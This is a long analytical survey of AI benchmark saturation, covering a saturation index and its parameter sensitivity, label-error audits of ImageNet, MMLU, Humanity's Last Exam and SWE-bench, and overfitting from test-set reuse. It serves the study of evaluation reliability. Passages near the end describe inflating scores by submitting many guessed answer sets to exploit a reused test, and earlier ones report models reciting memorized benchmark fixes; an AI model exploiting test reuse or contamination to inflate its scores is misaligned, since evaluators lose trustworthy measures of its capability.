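Akhtar and colleagues asked whether a benchmark could still distinguish between the best models, rather than studying the shape of its score curve. They reviewed 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. The reports used 190 benchmarks in total. The researchers kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had reasonably current leaderboards, then added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. The final set had 60 benchmarks, and 23 researchers recorded the properties of each.

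Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with an estimate of the noise in that gap. If s₁ and s₅ are the two scores as fractions and n is the number of test questions, the calculation is

n_eff = n^α

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n_eff]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = e^(−R²)

With α = 1, SE is the usual sampling error for the difference between two scores. R is the gap between the scores divided by that error. The index S equals 1 if the two models tie, and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "high" from 0.7 and "very high" from 0.9. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had at least high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

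These counts depend on α, which Akhtar and colleagues set to 0.5 by default. At that setting, the formula treats a 1,000-question test as if it had only about 32 questions. If the best model scores 92% on such a test and the fifth-best scores 90%, the estimated noise is 7.2 points and the index is 0.93, which counts as very high. With the same scores and α = 1, the noise is 1.3 points and the index is 0.09, which counts as low.

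Akhtar and colleagues reduced the effective size because their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. At full size, the largest tests would have had tiny error estimates and would almost always have looked unsaturated. Question sampling is also arguably not the only source of noise, since leaderboards often mix results from different prompts and testing setups. But the default implies that this extra noise is 5.6 times the sampling error on a test of 1,000 questions and ten times on a test of 10,000, and there is no particular reason to expect those ratios.

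Akhtar and colleagues published detailed enough figures for five benchmarks to repeat the calculation with α = 1. The last column below gives the results.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth | Index, α = 0.5 | Index, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 point | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
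| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

The order of the benchmarks hardly changes, but their saturation labels change. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, moves from high to very low. Math-500, a set of competition problems, moves from very high to low, even though its top five models all scored between 98.2% and 99.2%.

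Akhtar and colleagues answer this kind of objection with a sensitivity analysis. They recalculated the index for all 60 benchmarks with α at 0 and at 1, and separately with the top three models instead of the top five. The rankings stayed similar, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.92. They say that most benchmarks that changed category moved only to a neighbouring one, and conclude that the underlying signal is stable.

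That is good support for the ranking, and therefore for comparisons between kinds of benchmark, but not for the headline count. Only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five, when α changed from 0.5 to 1, and only 48% did when the index used the top three models instead of the top five. Raising α can only lower the index, so the number of highly saturated benchmarks at α = 1 cannot exceed 29 and is probably well below it.

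The category boundaries also don't match the usual test of statistical significance, which requires a gap of at least 1.96 times the noise, or about 0.02 on the index. At the default setting, the 11.4-point gap on Humanity's Last Exam is only 1.23 times the estimated noise, so the benchmark's top models would count as statistically tied. Yet Akhtar and colleagues give it as an example of a benchmark that still separates models well. With α = 1, the gap is 8.7 times the noise, which fits their description much better. But at that setting, the index labels Math-500 "low saturation" even though the gap between first and fifth is five questions, which is not statistically significant.

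### Saturated or merely stuck

The index treats the top score as the ceiling, so a benchmark can get a high value just because scores have stagnated. LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions, has the highest index of the five examples at both settings, even though the best models scored only about 79% on it. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as the models stagnating rather than completing the task, but they base this on the score, not the index.

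Majumdar found the same ambiguity in tests of factual questions. The index was high on Natural Questions and QuAC, although the top scores were well below perfect, while SimpleQA had higher scores and a lower index. He suggests that ambiguous questions limit scores on the first two, but a weakness shared by the models would produce the same pattern.

Other definitions give very different totals. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and counted one as saturated if the gap between the best and the median model was less than 5% of the possible score range. Only four (7%) qualified, compared with 48% in the survey by Akhtar and colleagues. The two studies used different benchmarks and models, so the definition does not explain the whole difference. But the median model is usually much weaker than the fifth-best, and a test can separate strong models from average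 ones long after it has stopped separating the leaders. Separation among the leaders matters to someone choosing between the top two models, while the four-benchmark figure is probably more relevant to a company that wants to know whether a cheap model is good enough.

### Which benchmarks saturate

Akhtar and colleagues used the index to test six common beliefs about which benchmarks saturate first.

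| Hypothesis | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests saturate faster than private ones | 56 public, 4 private | No significant difference |
| English-only tests saturate faster than multilingual ones | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | English-only tests were more saturated, but also 16 months older on average |
| Human-written tests resist saturation better than synthetic ones | Several methods of construction | Expert-written tests did better at similar ages; synthetic tests were too new to judge |
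| Multiple-choice and similar tests saturate faster than open-ended ones | 28 closed, 31 open-ended | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more popular tests saturate faster | All 60 | A weak trend with age; no significant link with popularity after allowing for age |
| Tests built from templates saturate faster | 14 templated, 46 others | No significant difference |

In a regression, which estimates the effect of each property while holding the others fixed, age and the number of test questions had the most consistent effects. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated and larger ones less so.

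The effect of size is partly built into the index, because n appears in the formula. A larger test gets a lower index even when the scores are identical. With scores of 92% and 90% and the default α, the index is 0.98 for a test of 100 questions and 0.78 for one of 10,000. Using more questions is still good advice, but the regression isn't evidence that models take longer to reach high scores on large benchmarks.

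The evidence that saturation increases with age is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The average index in the three age groups, from youngest to oldest, was 0.51, 0.52 and 0.60. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that the trend is not statistically significant by itself. If the 60 benchmarks were split about evenly between the groups, the 12-point difference would amount to two or three benchmarks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in language model evaluation, also treats the trend as suggestive, not as a law of benchmark ageing.

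A study of this design could easily miss a real age effect or produce a false one. Akhtar and colleagues compared old and new benchmarks at a single point in time rather than following each one as it aged. Developers tend to drop tests that no longer separate their models, so requiring a benchmark to appear in five recent reports may have removed many old, saturated ones. But an old benchmark has usually collected more results, and the top five scores on a leaderboard tend to be closer together when it lists more models, even if the models as a whole differ just as much.

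Akhtar and colleagues favour repeated exposure as the explanation for the age effect, with developers optimizing against the same fixed test until the top scores converge. They say their analysis doesn't identify the cause. A simpler possible explanation is that today's models do well on the older tests without any special preparation, because people wrote those tests to challenge weaker models.

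The finding on private test sets calls for the most caution. Akhtar and colleagues reject the hypothesis that public tests saturate faster, and in their June 2026 slides, which still cover 60 benchmarks, they list private tests among the safeguards that do not prevent saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, and 29 of the 60 were highly saturated. Four benchmarks drawn at random would have about a 6% chance of including none of the highly saturated ones. So even if all four private benchmarks had avoided high saturation, a simple count could not have reached the usual 5% threshold for significance. Akhtar and colleagues compared the index values directly, which is more sensitive, but four benchmarks are still far too few to rule out a sizeable benefit from keeping tests private.

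Private tests are still useful. Their main purpose is to stop leaked answers from inflating scores. If models learn to answer every question on a private test without leaked answers, it will saturate too, but its high scores will be easier to believe.

Age also complicates the comparison between benchmarks with and without documented faults. The 40 with documented faults, such as wrong answers or leaked questions, were more saturated than the 20 without, but they were also older, at 51.5 months on average against 30.9. Faults might cause saturation, or people might have had more time to find faults in the older tests.

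### Differences between models with the same score

Models that tie at the top of a benchmark may still differ greatly in capability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether models' written solutions contain information about their capability that their scores no longer do. To simulate a saturated benchmark, the researchers took questions that the three strongest models of one half-year had all answered correctly. They then collected correct solutions from models released in the next half-year and used them to try to predict how well those models would do on the harder questions. The tests covered science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

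The best method used a language model as a judge to compare solutions in pairs. For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, its average squared error was 0.26, about one-fifth of the baseline's. Three other methods, which used the text's length and style, a numerical summary of the text, or a score for each solution on its own, did not significantly beat the baseline. In coding, cybersecurity and science, the judge's predictions got much worse when the researchers removed the models' reasoning.

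The baseline was easy to beat because it predicted that every new model would be exactly as capable as the average model from the previous six months. A simple forecast that allowed for the usual rate of progress would have been a harder test. The judge was also unreliable in some periods. In mathematics and science, it failed to improve on the baseline in four of the ten cases, and it underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. Still, every solution it was given was correct, so the signal could not have come from differences in accuracy. Models that look identical on a saturated benchmark can therefore differ in ways that matter on harder questions.

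### How long benchmarks last

Recent estimates of a benchmark's useful life range from months to a few years. The AI Index Report 2026 from Stanford HAI says in a chapter's highlights that models now saturate tests in months that were meant to be challenging for years. Elsewhere in that chapter, it says that tests designed to be harder often remain useful for only a few years. Ho and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most benchmarks saturate "within years or even months". These broad estimates don't specify when a benchmark's life ends, which could be when a model passes the human score, when the record score stops rising or when the top models can no longer be told apart.

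GPQA came out in November 2023, when GPT-4 scored 38.8% on its Diamond subset. By the time Akhtar and colleagues collected their data, the best score was 87.7%. In May 2026, two and a half years after GPQA's release, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called it "clearly saturated" but also praised its "remarkable staying power".

The survey by Akhtar and colleagues comes closest to measuring how long benchmarks last. If 43% of the benchmarks under two years old were already highly saturated, then many popular tests stop separating the leading models within two years. That figure is subject to all the problems with α, though, and some of those benchmarks may be stagnant. Benchmarks also don't seem to saturate at a fixed age, since nearly half of those over five years old were not highly saturated.

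Scores can rise quickly on a benchmark that is not yet saturated. The AI Index reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose by 30 percentage points in a year. On OSWorld, which tests AI agents on computer tasks, accuracy rose from about 12% to 66.3%. Both tests still had plenty of room for higher scores, and such large gains are easy to detect. At that pace, though, neither was likely to have room for many more years.

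Benchmarks used to last longer, at least in computer vision. Ott and colleagues found that work on image classification started growing rapidly in 2013 and was still producing new records well into 2021, and they chose ImageNet as their example of continuous growth. Language benchmarks started later, and many of them flattened sooner. By the time of an earlier AI Index, which covered more than 50 benchmarks, flattening seemed to be general. In *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation*, Stanford HAI's interview about that edition, a researcher said most benchmarks were reaching a point "where we cannot do much better", at 80–90% accuracy. That may well have been a fair description of the scores, but it overstated the limits of at least some tests, since language models now exceed 90% on MMLU.

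The shortest lifespans may also be specific to one type of test. Epoch AI argues that the benchmarks now saturating are mostly text-only, quick to complete, easy to grade and within the ability of human experts, and that dropping any one of those restrictions leaves plenty of room for benchmarks that are not yet saturated. In an informal trial, its staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models to find the step in the manual that first used each part. The best models got about 40% right. Akhtar and colleagues included only text-based benchmarks, so their 48% figure is weak evidence about tests like this one.

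## Audits that look for faults in the test itself

Auditors check a benchmark's questions to find out whether the remaining errors come from the models or the answer key. They usually flag suspect items, ask several people to judge each one independently, correct or remove the faulty ones, and rescore the same models. The fault rates they report range from 0.15% on MNIST to about 30% on SWE-Bench Pro, so it isn't safe to assume a standard gap between a benchmark's ceiling and 100%.

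### What an audit can find

Checking every item takes a lot of work, so auditors tend to start with those that good models get wrong. This works well for finding wrong answer keys and tests that reject correct work. It works badly for finding mistakes that the models share with the key, or tests lax enough to pass poor work, because auditors don't look closely at items the models get right. Such an audit therefore gives a minimum number of faults, most of which lower scores. A random sample avoids this bias but is less precise. If 6% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, checking 500 random items gives a margin of about 2 points either way, which is too wide to determine how many real mistakes the best models make.

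Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used the flagging approach on ten popular datasets. For each dataset, they ran a model on examples it had not trained on and flagged the ones where it confidently predicted a different label. Five paid online workers then reviewed each flagged example (or, for two very large datasets, each one in a random sample). They could choose the official label, the model's predicted label, both or neither. If fewer than three of the five accepted the official label, the researchers counted that label as an error.

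About half of the flagged labels were wrong, and the average error rate was at least 3.3%. CIFAR-10 had 54 label errors in its test set, and MNIST had 15 in 10,000 images. The best MNIST models make 13 mistakes, so that benchmark is saturated and the ranking of the top models is no longer informative. ImageNet had 2,916 errors in 50,000 images, or about 6%, but that count includes 597 images for which most workers thought both labels applied and 598 for which they reached no majority. Only about 1,700 labels were plainly wrong.

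Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. But on the mislabelled images, larger models matched the wrong official labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often, apparently because they had also learned the labellers' habits.

### Relabelling ImageNet

Those habits came from the way ImageNet's creators built it, which *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes. The creators searched the web for each category's name and used the search term as the proposed label. Workers then saw a grid of results and picked the pictures that contained the object. Nobody told them what the other categories were or asked them to choose the best one. A picture of a desk with a computer, a keyboard and a mouse could therefore end up under any of those names,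 depending on which search had found it.

When Tsipras and colleagues asked new workers to label 10,000 of the images more fully, they found that 2,156 contained objects from more than one category. In 650 of these, most workers chose a main object other than the official one. Models still predicted the official label far more often than they would have by picking one of the objects at random. For example, a picture of a soldier in a spiked helmet may have the official label "pickelhaube", the name of the helmet, although most people would call the uniform the main object. A model can learn that such pictures are usually labeled "pickelhaube".

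Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, tested how much of the progress on ImageNet came from learning such conventions. They collected candidate labels from a varied group of models and kept the official label wherever all the models agreed with it. Five people reviewed each of the remaining 24,889 images. The new scoring rule accepted any label the reviewers judged to be present.

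Among the weaker half of the models compared, each extra point on the old labels went with 0.86 points on the new ones, compared with only 0.51 among the stronger half. The most telling evidence is a calculation for an imaginary model that recognizes every object and picks one valid label at random. It would match the official label on about 30% of the "desktop computer" images, because nearly all of them also show a monitor, a keyboard or a desk. Two leading models scored 71%. Better object recognition can't explain the difference, since the imaginary model already recognizes everything, so the two models must have learned which object the official label tends to name.

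By 2020, part of each new ImageNet record came from models getting better at predicting the original labels, even where those labels were wrong. The rest of the gain could still be real, because the best models had an error rate of about 9% on the new labels and so had room to improve.

Later researchers found that the corrections also contained errors. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, compared several relabelling projects and found that only 33% of the validation images (the 50,000 that researchers use as the test set) had been given identical labels by more than one project. Some classes have no clear boundary. "Laptop" and "notebook" are separate classes, for example, and "tiger cat" includes domestic cats, wild cats and actual tigers. In the "canoe" class, the training images are mostly of canoes, while the validation images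 are all of kayaks.

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt so far. Seven trained annotators checked all 50,000 validation images in groups of related classes, revising the class definitions as they went and drawing a box around each object that a viewer would notice immediately. They rejected about 12% of the official labels. Of all the images, 8.3% belonged to a different class than the official one, and another 3.8% contained nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images had several valid labels.

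Volkov and colleagues rescored current models, leaving out the images with no valid class, and the table shows the results. The last column comes from a stricter test on crops that each contain only one labelled object.

| Model | Kind of model | Original labels | New labels | Single-object crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Trained on ImageNet labels | 91.3% | 91.4% | 77.8% |
| EfficientNetV2 | Trained on ImageNet labels | 87.1% | 88.2% | 76.7% |
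| SigLIP2-g | Trained on captioned web images | 86.7% | 89.0% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal language model | 72.5% | 77.6% | not given |
| Gemma 4 | Multimodal language model | 69.5% | 74.9% | 65.8% |

The new labels raised scores by at most 1.2 points for models trained on ImageNet and by 5 to 6 points for multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text.

### Do the old labels favour models trained on them?

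The difference in gains suggests that they do, but it could also be because GPT-5.4 had many more answers marked wrong that a correction could overturn. It missed 27% of the images under the old labels, while EVA-02 missed only 9%. A fairer comparison is between EfficientNetV2 and SigLIP2-g, which had almost the same score on the old labels. SigLIP2-g gained 2.3 points and EfficientNetV2 gained 1.2, which was enough to reverse their order.

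The official labels agree with the new ones on 91.4% of the images that have a valid class, so a perfect model that never matched a wrong label could score at most 91.4% on the old test. Its expected score would be lower, because it would often name a different object in pictures that contain several. According to the published figures, EVA-02 scored 91.3%, although it is far from perfect. Its correct answers on the correctly labelled images could account for at most 88.5 percentage points of that score, even if they all matched the official labels. The rest must have come from the roughly 4,150 images with wrong labels, so EVA-02 must have given the wrong official answer on at least a third of them.

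Some of those matches are probably mistakes that a model and a human labeller would both make, such as confusing two nearly identical snakes. But a shared convention would naturally explain many of the others, since the training labels came from the same process. EVA-02's old score is therefore near the ceiling but leaves out real errors, and a plateau at that level would be poor evidence about how well models can recognize objects.

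The new labels may have their own bias. Annotators saw the top 20 predictions from OpenCLIP, a model trained, like SigLIP, on captioned web images. In an ongoing second round of checking, they see suggestions from multimodal language models instead. Volkov and colleagues removed the models' names and made the suggestions optional, but acknowledge that the suggestions might still nudge people towards certain labels.

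Multilabel scoring is also more lenient than the old rule, because a model gets credit for naming any valid object in the image. Under it, GPT-5.4 got about 2,450 more images right. It answered correctly on about 1,830 of the images whose official label was wrong, so at least 620 of the extra correct answers, or a quarter, must have come from images where the official label was already acceptable and GPT-5.4 had named something else that was also there. Giving credit for these answers seems fair, but it makes the new scores incomparable with a decade of published results.

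The single-object crops return to strict scoring. Scores were 10 to 14 points lower than on whole images, and EVA-02 lost its lead over SigLIP2-g. Part of the drop is unrelated to leniency, because some crops show minor objects and many remove some of the surroundings. On average, a crop covers 82% of the original image.

Better labels narrow the gap between the two families but don't close it. EVA-02 led GPT-5.4 by 18.8 points on the old labels and leads by 13.7 on the new ones. An earlier, partial relabelling in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) nearly halved the gap between the best models of each type. But it left out most of the animal species that only an expert can tell apart, and general-purpose models may well be weakest on those species.

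### Word classes and exam questions

Accuracy on part-of-speech tagging, which means marking each word in a text as a noun, a verb and so on, plateaued at about 97%. Many researchers thought people could be no more consistent than that. In *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%* (2011), Manning traced this belief to a note in early releases of the Penn Treebank, the standard collection of hand-tagged news text, which gave an estimated error rate of about 3%. But two annotators working from scratch had disagreed on 7.2% of words, while a different project with more detailed rules reached 99.3% agreement, so the supposed human limit was mostly due to the instructions annotators were given.

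Manning examined 100 mistakes made by a good tagger. In 15.5% of them the official tag was wrong, and in another 28% the annotators had been inconsistent because the manual gave no rule. (The half comes from splitting unclear cases between two categories.) If the sample is typical, these two kinds of fault lowered the tagger's score by about 1.2 points, which would put the ceiling a little under 99%. Faults in the test therefore explain part of the plateau, but more than half of the mistakes had other causes. Avoiding many of those would have required understanding the whole sentence or even the sentences around it.

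He then wrote a couple of hundred rules to correct the most common faults. On the development data, which he used for comparing versions, correcting only the training text lowered accuracy from 97.28% to 97.21%, because the tagger had learned the corrected tags but was scored against the uncorrected ones. Correcting both raised it to 97.75%. On the final test set, the corrections added 0.35 points, compared with 0.11 from all the improvements to the tagger since his group's 2003 version. Consistent tags are easier to predict, so the scores on corrected text are for a slightly easier task, but they show how much progress was possible from correcting the data, which few people were working on. Neural networks did not end the plateau on the original data. Lecture slides from UT Austin in 2019 put the best taggers at 97.5%.

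*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test, contain errors, a share similar to what Northcutt's audit found in ImageNet. Virology was the worst subject examined, and 57% of the virology questions checked had errors. A third of the questions checked had a wrong official answer, and others were unclear or had several correct options.

With 6.49% of the questions faulty, a model that answered every sound question correctly and missed every faulty one would score 93.5%. If it guessed randomly among four options on the faulty ones and got a quarter of them right, it would score about 95%. The growth curve fitted to MMLU records levels off at 94%, which agrees well with the audit. MMLU is probably genuinely saturated, and the last few points are very weak evidence of what models know.

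Models sometimes chose the official answer even when it was wrong, and *Are We Done with MMLU?* treats this as possible evidence that they had memorized the test. The pattern is suggestive, but a model could also have learned the same popular misconception as the person who wrote the question.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam was meant to last longer than its predecessors. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 2,500 very hard questions from experts, and Scale AI reported that the first models tested got fewer than 10% of them right. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported a best score of 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2%. It used tools, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but tools alone can hardly explain a ninefold increase.

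The answer key to Humanity's Last Exam has been in dispute almost from the start. In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse checked 321 chemistry and biology questions, using human experts and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about half, while the remaining fifth depended on interpretation. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

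The way the organizers chose questions made this worse. They wanted questions that the leading models of the time would fail, and models usually fail a question whose answer key is wrong. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong answers. Existing models solve 90% of the sound questions and never match a wrong key. If the organizers keep only the questions that models miss, they are left with 95 sound ones and all 50 bad ones. Selection alone has raised the error rate from 5% to 34%. Any benchmark that selects for difficulty this way needs much stricter checking than an ordinary exam.

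*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited the whole test. Experts reviewed each question and its answer, with repeated attempts by several models as a cross-check. Two teams then proposed repairs independently, and a third group made the final decision. The audit approved 668 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The figure of 668 understates the number of good questions, because some revisions changed only the written explanation, which doesn't affect scores, and "uncertain" often meant that the team lacked the expertise to decide.

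After the revisions, GPT-5.2's score on the text-only questions rose from 33.4% to 43.3%, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 40.4% to 48.2%. The models' ranking barely changed. Where the auditors had changed the question or the answer, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52%. Dividing its overall gain by its gain on those questions suggests that they made up about a quarter of the test, and most of the other models' figures imply nearly the same share. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as one source of evidence, so some revisions may have moved the answer key towards answers that models tend to give. The gains are therefore probably slightly overstated.

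If a quarter of the questions have a fault that matters, a model that missed all of them could score at most about 75%. The real ceiling is somewhat higher, because models got between 8% and 20% of those questions right before the revisions. Claude Fable 5.2's 74.2% is already close to that ceiling. If scores on the original version flatten out in the high 70s, the faulty questions would be a simpler explanation than a limit to the models' expert knowledge.

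The original organizers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half of which test reasoning and half knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks AI models, adopted it in October in place of the full exam. Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score, 68%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both answered 78% of the reasoning questions correctly, but only 58% and 50% of the knowledge questions, respectively. If the new questions are sound, most of the remaining room for improvement is in knowing obscure facts, which a plateau in the combined score would not show.

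### SWE-bench Verified

Faults are harder to define in programming benchmarks, because there is no single correct answer. SWE-bench uses hidden tests to check whether a model's fix works. These tests come from the software project's history, where a developer wrote them for one particular fix, so a different fix that is just as good may fail.

In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems to screen out faulty ones, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. When progress on the benchmark slowed to six points in six months, OpenAI went back to the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, even though all had passed the first review.

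The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that accepted only one specific way of writing the solution. In one case, the tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that didn't appear in the problem description, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests checked for things that the description didn't specify. For example, the tests for one task covered three bugs in a mathematics library, but the description mentioned only one.

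About 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are flawed, which implies a ceiling near 84%. The best model of early 2026 scored 80.9%, only about three points below that ceiling, so the slowdown looked like saturation. However, OpenAI had audited only tasks that o3 struggled with, so it had little chance of finding tests that were too easy to pass.

Other evidence suggested that the scores were partly inflated. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. For one of these tasks, the tests required an option called "edit_only". The model's written reasoning included a remark that this option might have been added in a later version of the software, information that could have come only from its training data.

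OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about every task. GPT-5 was given the official fix and had up to 15 turns to elicit details that it had not supplied. Each model reproduced at least some of the material. Given little more than the task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash recited the problem and the exact change to the code. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. This shows that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much it raised their scores, because a model that remembered a fix might have been able to work it out anyway. OpenAI did find that models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it.

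Later models scored well above the implied ceiling. Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 88.6% and Claude Mythos at 93.9%. Even if Mythos solved all 418 other tasks, it must also have passed about 52 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers judged extremely difficult or impossible. By the same calculation, Opus 4.8 passed at least 25 of them.

A model may pass such a task by remembering the fix or by guessing the missing detail from the style of the surrounding code, which is a real programming skill but an odd one to test. The reviewers may also have been too pessimistic about some tasks. Better testing conditions can also help. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that scores improved significantly in February 2026 after an upgrade to its scaffold, software environments and limits on text length.

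Memory of the 500 tasks is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In Anthropic's results, collected in a set of notes on *SWE-bench*, Mythos Preview also beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 24 points on the Pro version and by 10 on a version in nine programming languages. The model had clearly improved, but one can't tell by how much from a score that includes dozens of supposedly impossible tasks. Scores also passed the supposed plateau near 81% within months, so it was not the limit of the method.

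### SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Its tasks are longer and more realistic. Models had also memorized less of it, and none could recite a complete fix in OpenAI's tests. The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which looked like healthy progress on a sound test.

In July, OpenAI published an audit and withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and the models' attempts. AI agents then investigated each one by running the code, and a researcher made the final judgement. This process identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks in the same depth, so the true number could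 be higher.

The best score of 80.3% is above the ceiling of about 70% that this estimate seems to imply, partly because some broken tasks have lax tests that let an incomplete fix pass. The engineers named lax tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

Lax tests can't account for the whole excess. A model that scores 80.3% has passed 587 tasks. The engineers counted 482 sound tasks, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Only about 69 of the broken tasks had lax tests as their main fault, which leaves at least 36 passes on tasks with overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions, or at least 26 using the agents' lower count. To pass those tasks, the model must have guessed or remembered what the tests required, unless the reviewers were wrong to call them broken.

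By the same arithmetic, broken tasks can't account for the whole 57-point rise. When the best score was 23.3%, the leading model had passed about 170 tasks, so it had solved at most 35% of the 482 sound ones. The later model must have solved at least 338 of them, or 70%, even if it also passed every broken task. Success on the sound tasks therefore at least roughly doubled in eight months. Some of that gain could still come from fixes that the newer model had seen in training, which an audit of the tests can't rule out.

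## New test sets built to check old results

Reusing a test can make its scores less reliable, even if every answer in the key is correct. For years researchers checked their models on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and the same 50,000 ImageNet images, and kept whatever scored best. Some of the later gains might therefore come from adaptive overfitting and fail to appear on other images. The most direct check is to collect new images in the same way and run the old models on them. For both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, every model scored lower on the new images, but the models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones.

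### How reuse could wear out a test set

A test score is a fair estimate of a model's accuracy only if the model doesn't depend on the test examples. It starts to depend on them as soon as a researcher uses one score to decide what to try next. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gave the ImageNet contest as one example of this danger.

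The possible error in the scores depends on the number of models, k, and the number of test examples, n. If researchers fix all k models in advance, the largest error in any score grows roughly as √(log k / n). If they choose each model after seeing the earlier scores, the largest error grows roughly as √(k / n) in the worst case. With 1,000 models and 10,000 examples, and ignoring constant factors, these formulas give about 2.6 and 32 percentage points.

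Someone trying to cheat could get close to that worst case. Suppose they submit thousands of sets of random guesses to a test of yes-or-no questions. A few sets will score 51% by luck, so their guesses contain a little information about the answer key. A vote that gives more weight to the luckier sets can score well above 50% on this test, but it would still get 50% on new questions.

Dwork and colleagues proposed a safeguard that lets researchers use the test set only through a program. If a model does about as well on the test set as on the training set, the program reports only that. Otherwise, it reports the test score with random noise added. Most benchmarks still report the score without added noise.

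### Why the worst case is unlikely

People who build image classifiers don't behave like the random guesser, and several features of their work seem to protect the test set.

The number of possible answers is one factor in how easily reusing a test set can inflate scores. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that in the worst case, the number of attempts needed to inflate a score by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of classes, and ImageNet has 1,000. They also attacked ImageNet directly, starting from a good model's predictions and concentrating on the answers it rated most likely for each image. Their best attack gained about 3 points after 5,000 attempts, and nobody is likely to use such a sophisticated method by accident.

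Models also resemble one another. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, the two models in a pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. If a test set suits one model, it probably suits a similar model too, so testing the second adds little chance of getting a high score by luck. By the standard calculation, researchers could test about 257,000 models on ImageNet's 50,000 images and have a 95% chance that every score is within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Accounting for similarity raises that number of models about fourfold. However, both figures assume that researchers choose the models in advance, which they don't do in practice.

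*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) gives a limit on overfitting that covers choices made after seeing test scores. It imagines an expert who fell asleep when the test set was created, and estimates how many bits of instructions the expert would need to rebuild a later model. Those instructions must include anything the designers learned from the test set, so the shorter they are, the less room there is for overfitting. For ResNet-152, a well-known image network, the count was between 426 and 1,032 bits, depending on the method. The network's measured error, with five guesses per image, was 4.49%, and the calculation gives upper limits of 7.4% to 9.5% on its true error. Even the highest limit is below the 11% error of the best model in the 2013 contest, so at least some of the progress since then was real. However, the count depends on judgement about what the expert already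 knew, and the limit is too loose to distinguish 4 percentage points of overfitting from none.

### Rebuilding two test sets

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeating the original collection process for each as closely as they could.

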